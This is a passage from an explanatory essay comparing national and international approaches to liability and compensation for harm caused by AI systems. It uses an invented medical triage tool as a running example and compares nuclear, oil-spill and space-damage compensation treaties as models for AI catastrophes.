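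National rules partly agree on what online services must do after notice. China, India and Brazil all hold services liable for at least some unlawful content once they know about it, but differ on who can give notice and how quickly the service must act. India allows two hours for complaints about intimate images, while the American Take It Down Act allows 48 hours. China has also extended its notice rule to accusations written by a chatbot, which the Indian and Brazilian rules for user content fit poorly.

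Countries agree much less on software and compensation. Australia counts software as goods, the Japanese government says software alone is not a product, and the position in South Korea and India is uncertain. A user injured by a chatbot would normally have to prove fault in China but could rely on strict liability in Brazil.

### Copying safety duties and copying liability rules

European influence is easiest to see in the safety duties. AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, a reference work from the University of Zurich, describes Brazil's AI bill as heavily influenced by the EU's AI Act. It also describes a bill Colombia's government submitted in May 2025, which has four risk levels, like the AI Act. Both bills add civil liability rules, which the AI Act does not contain. Vietnam also combined risk categories with its own liability rule, based on its Civil Code.

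Safety duties are easier to copy than liability rules because a legislature can put them in a new statute and appoint a regulator. A new liability rule has to fit the civil code, court procedure and insurance market, and it may affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. There is also little European law on AI liability to copy so far, because the Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal and the new product liability rules do not yet cover any products.

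Countries have copied European liability law before. After the European directive of 1985, Australia adopted similar product liability rules in 1992, Japan in 1994 and South Korea in 2000. The directive defined products as movables, with electricity included, and the Japanese and Korean statutes still use the word "movable". A second directive has since added software to the EU's definition, but Japan and South Korea have not added it to theirs. Today's disagreement about software therefore comes partly from that earlier convergence. Japan took nine years to follow the first directive and South Korea fifteen, so it is too early to conclude that they will not follow the second.

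Copying only the safety duties can leave a gap. According to the AI Policy Observatory, critics of Brazil's bill point out that the AI Act belongs to a larger set of European laws that Brazil lacks. A similar gap can affect compensation. If a law requires the triage provider to record its test results but gives the patient no way to obtain them, the records may help a regulator but not the patient's claim.

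### How a voluntary standard becomes the test of care

Under a fault rule, a judge has to decide what a careful company would have done. Few judges can work that out from the design of a neural network, so they look at technical standards, official filings and what other companies do. The Hangzhou court, for example, considered the chatbot provider's security filings and the measures customary in its industry.

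Suppose an industry body publishes a voluntary standard for medical AI that recommends testing a tool on at least 500 patients in each major group and reporting the error rate for each. The triage provider tests its tool on 3,000 patients, only 40 of whom are women with heart attacks and no chest pain, and publishes only the average error rate. No regulator can fine the provider for ignoring the standard. But when the injured patient sues, her expert can show the judge the recommended test and say that three competitors ran it for about $50,000 each, and the provider then has to explain why it didn't.

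If she wins, other companies will probably start running the test even without a new law. Insurers may ask for it before offering cover, and hospitals may require it in their contracts. The next judge will then find that most of the industry runs the test, which makes it still harder to defend a company that skipped it.

Courts differ in how much weight they give to common practice. In 1996 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a boy who suffered brain damage after a spinal anaesthetic. The drug's leaflet called for blood pressure readings every two minutes, but his doctor had arranged for them every five, as many doctors did at the time. The court held that common practice did not excuse this, and that a doctor who departs from the leaflet without good reason is presumed negligent. By similar reasoning, if the triage tool's manual requires a nurse to review every low ranking of a woman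 over 50, a clinic could be at fault for skipping the review even if every other clinic skips it too. The Hangzhou test is easier on companies because a service only has to be at least as reliable as the market average.

A standard can also protect a company that follows it, because judges in negligence cases usually treat compliance as good evidence of care, though seldom as conclusive. That is reasonable if the standard is demanding. But if the standard only limits the average error rate, a provider can meet it and show the certificate in court while selling a tool that works badly for women. Victims therefore have a strong interest in who writes the standards. Companies have the most engineers to send to the drafting committees, and future patients don't yet know that they will need a representative there.

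### One design or several

When countries set different standards, a company can often meet all of them with one product, and the strictest rule then protects people in countries that never adopted it. If one country requires the company to keep logs for at least six months and another for at least two years, it can keep them all for two years. If one requires a visible label on synthetic video and another requires embedded data, it can add both.

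This fails when the requirements conflict. The triage tool, for instance, can be set to flag more patients as urgent. It then misses fewer heart attacks but moves more healthy people to the front of the queue, which delays others. In this invented example, the provider can choose among three settings.

| Setting | Missed per 100 heart attacks | False alarms per 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 30 |
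| Middle | 5 | 20 |
| Selective | 10 | 12 |

Suppose one country allows at most 3 missed heart attacks per 100, and another, with crowded emergency departments, allows at most 15 false alarms. None of the model's current settings meets both standards. The provider could sell the cautious setting in the first country and the selective one in the second. Or it could train a better model that misses 2 heart attacks and raises 14 false alarms, which would meet both standards and be safer for patients in each country. Offering two settings costs almost nothing, so the provider will probably do that unless it expects liability or competition to make the better model worthwhile.

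A safer version sold abroad can also be useful evidence. If the provider sells the selective setting in a third country that has no standard, an injured patient there can cite the cautious setting sold elsewhere as proof that the company knew how to miss fewer heart attacks. She would not necessarily win, because the provider could answer that fewer false alarms also protect patients. Her argument would be much stronger if the foreign version were better in every respect and the provider had withheld it to save money.

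### Treaties, guides and declarations

No international instrument discussed here gives the patient a right to compensation that she could take to court.

The most legally ambitious effort is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty open to countries outside Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, of which only Israel, Japan and Uruguay are outside Europe and North America. The EU is the only signatory on the list to have ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, according to the Council of Europe (2025). The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state.

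Even once in force, the convention would leave most compensation law to each country. Article 9 requires accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, countries can meet this duty by keeping existing frameworks, and civil liability is one possible measure. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, again within each country's legal system. Countries can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". Japan could therefore probably ratify the convention without counting software as a product.

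The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide on AI governance in 2024 and expanded it to cover generative AI in 2025. Both documents are voluntary and advise organisations to assess risks and decide how closely people should supervise a system. A lawyer in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could therefore cite them as evidence of what careful companies do.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has taken a similarly general approach. In a July 2025 statement, BRICS leaders called for "effective accountability mechanisms", said that fragmentation of global AI governance must be avoided "at all costs", and supported each country's right to set its own rules. These positions are compatible if countries agree on technical standards and keep their own liability laws, which is roughly what the statement proposes. The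 statement contains no rule on compensation. The leaders' declaration of September 2026 describes AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The ministry's summary lists the organisation's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI, and doesn't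 mention liability or compensation. China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have quite different liability rules, and nothing in the summary would require those rules to change.

An action plan on AI ethics, released at the Shanghai conference that followed, calls on countries to manage risks throughout a system's life "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). China also plans to encourage companies along the supply chain to clarify their rights and responsibilities. If that produces standard contracts, a hospital might find it easier to recover money from a software provider, but a patient's claim would still depend on national law.

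### Harm too large for ordinary lawsuits

Suppose criminals use an AI system to disable power grids in five countries, causing losses of $40 billion, and the developer has assets of $2 billion. If the victims shared those assets in proportion to their losses, each would receive five cents per dollar lost. But the first claimants to win judgments might take most of the money, leaving nothing for victims in countries with slow courts. Judges in each country would also have to decide separately whether the developer should have prevented the misuse.

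Governments have dealt with comparable problems in three older industries by deciding in advance who pays.

| | Nuclear accidents (Paris and Brussels conventions) | Oil spills from tankers (1992 conventions) | Damage on Earth from space objects (1972 convention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's operator, without proof of fault | The ship's owner, without proof of fault | The state that launched the object, without proof of fault |
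| First layer | At least €700 million, which the operator must insure | Up to about $125 million, depending on the ship's size | No limit |
| Further money | €500 million from the state where the plant is, then €300 million from member states together | A fund brings the total to about $280 million; an optional second fund raises it to about $1 billion | None |
| Who brings the claim | The victims | The victims | Normally the victims' government |

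The nuclear conventions channel liability to the operator, so victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and the operator knows what it has to insure. Claims go to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. Tran notes that the Paris Convention now allows thirty years for personal injury claims, because radiation can cause illness long after an accident.

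The Fukushima disaster shows that insurance may cover only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Japan's nuclear law makes operators strictly liable without a limit and required the plant's operator, TEPCO, to have financial security of 120 billion yen. TEPCO has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over 80 times as much, with money that a government-backed body advanced. In 2016, a Tokyo court rejected claims against the reactor suppliers because the law made only TEPCO liable.

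The oil funds get their money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea in a year, so the industry that benefits from the trade pays for damage above a shipowner's limit. Even so, the money available can be too little. After the *Hebei Spirit* spilled about 10,900 tons of crude off South Korea in 2007, losses exceeded what was available from the shipowner's insurer and the fund, and the Korean government had to help cover the rest. South Korea joined the second fund in 2010.

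Under the space convention, governments pursue claims through diplomacy. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million in 1981. No Canadian had to sue a foreign space agency, but victims depend on their government, which may prefer to protect its relations with a powerful state.

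### Adapting the treaties to AI

The nuclear model has attracted the most interest. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that developers of the most advanced models be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and be required to insure against them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory nuclear-style insurance for AI companies. An insurer with billions at stake would have good reason to inspect a model before release, and could refuse cover if the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

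Tran examines the difficulties without proposing a particular scheme. Drafters would have to define an "AI incident", which is harder than recognising a damaged reactor. A slow increase in discrimination or false information might never qualify. They would also have to decide which party to channel liability to. A nuclear operator is usually a large company with a fixed plant, whereas a small firm may build a medical chatbot on another company's model. The firm can't pay if it is liable, but it has less reason to test its own changes if only the model's developer is liable.

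Another objection to channelling, which Germany and Austria raised when governments drafted the Paris Convention, is that it is unjust. It lets a careless supplier avoid paying victims and may overburden the operator. A right of recourse against the supplier could reduce the first problem, but suppliers resist it. India's 2010 nuclear law let an operator recover money from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor companies objected for years, and Parliament removed the provision when it replaced the law in December 2025. AI developers might similarly refuse to supply a country that made them repay local deployers after a catastrophe.

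Money is another source of conflict. If every member had to guarantee €500 million, many poorer countries could not join, although their people might be among the victims. If each country chose its own minimum, much as the Vienna Convention on nuclear damage lets states set their own liability limits, some would choose very little. Tran also warns that public guarantees could leave taxpayers covering the losses while AI companies keep the profits.

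An AI fund could instead follow the oil conventions and charge the largest buyers of computing power or AI services. That would avoid a taxpayer guarantee, and governments could charge higher rates for models with weaker safeguards. The use of open-weight models on private computers would be difficult to count, but the oil funds work by charging oil receivers, who are easier to count than their customers. A fund that covered only the main commercial suppliers would still have far more money than a single bankrupt developer.

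The space model would make a state liable for catastrophes caused by developers it supervises, which would give the state a strong reason to inspect them. This model is also the least likely to attract the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers and would face the largest claims. Tran thinks rivalry between the two countries makes any agreement on liability harder.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made a proposal that does not depend on a treaty. He argues that American courts should award extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. For example, if an AI agent caused $1 million of damage, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same failure would have caused $10 billion, the court would add the expected value of the larger loss, which is another $1 million. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.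 However, judges would struggle to estimate such a small probability, and many countries reject punitive damages.

### Does fragmentation raise or lower the level of care?

One view is that countries should keep experimenting with different liability rules. Nobody yet knows whether Vietnam's strict rule for deployers will compensate more patients than China's fault rule, or whether hospitals will stop buying the systems Vietnam's rule covers. It would be much harder to find out if every country adopted the same rule in 2027. A treaty could also delay corrections. India narrowed its compensation rule for clinical trials a year after introducing it, and would have taken longer if a treaty had fixed the rule. The benefit of experimenting depends on countries publishing data on claims, insurance prices and injuries, and few do.

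The opposing view is that companies will take only as much care as the weakest rule requires. That depends largely on whether they can limit a safeguard to certain countries. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who named the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect", argues that this spread occurs when companies find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets.

Suppose the triage provider sells in 20 countries. Retraining the model would cost $600,000 and make it safer everywhere. This would reduce the compensation the provider expects to pay by $150,000 in each of five countries with strong liability, and by $5,000 in each of the other fifteen. The total saving is $825,000, so the provider retrains the model and patients in all 20 countries benefit. If only three countries had strong liability, the saving would be $535,000, and a provider that considered nothing else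 would leave the model as it was, even for patients in those three.

If the provider can instead pay for extra human review at $30,000 per country, it will do so for the five countries with strong liability but not the other fifteen. Countries with weak liability therefore benefit from other countries' rules when safety is part of the model, but much less when the company can provide it country by country.

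Weak liability rules in some countries can also lower the standard of care in countries with stronger rules. If a court asks only whether a provider was as careful as the market average, and most of the market operates where nobody pays for injuries, that average may be low. A judge can avoid this by asking which precautions were available and what they cost. Countries could make that easier by agreeing on how to measure a tool's errors, even if they never agree on who should pay. For example, a patient in Hanoi could then rely on an error test that a regulator in Seoul had already required.
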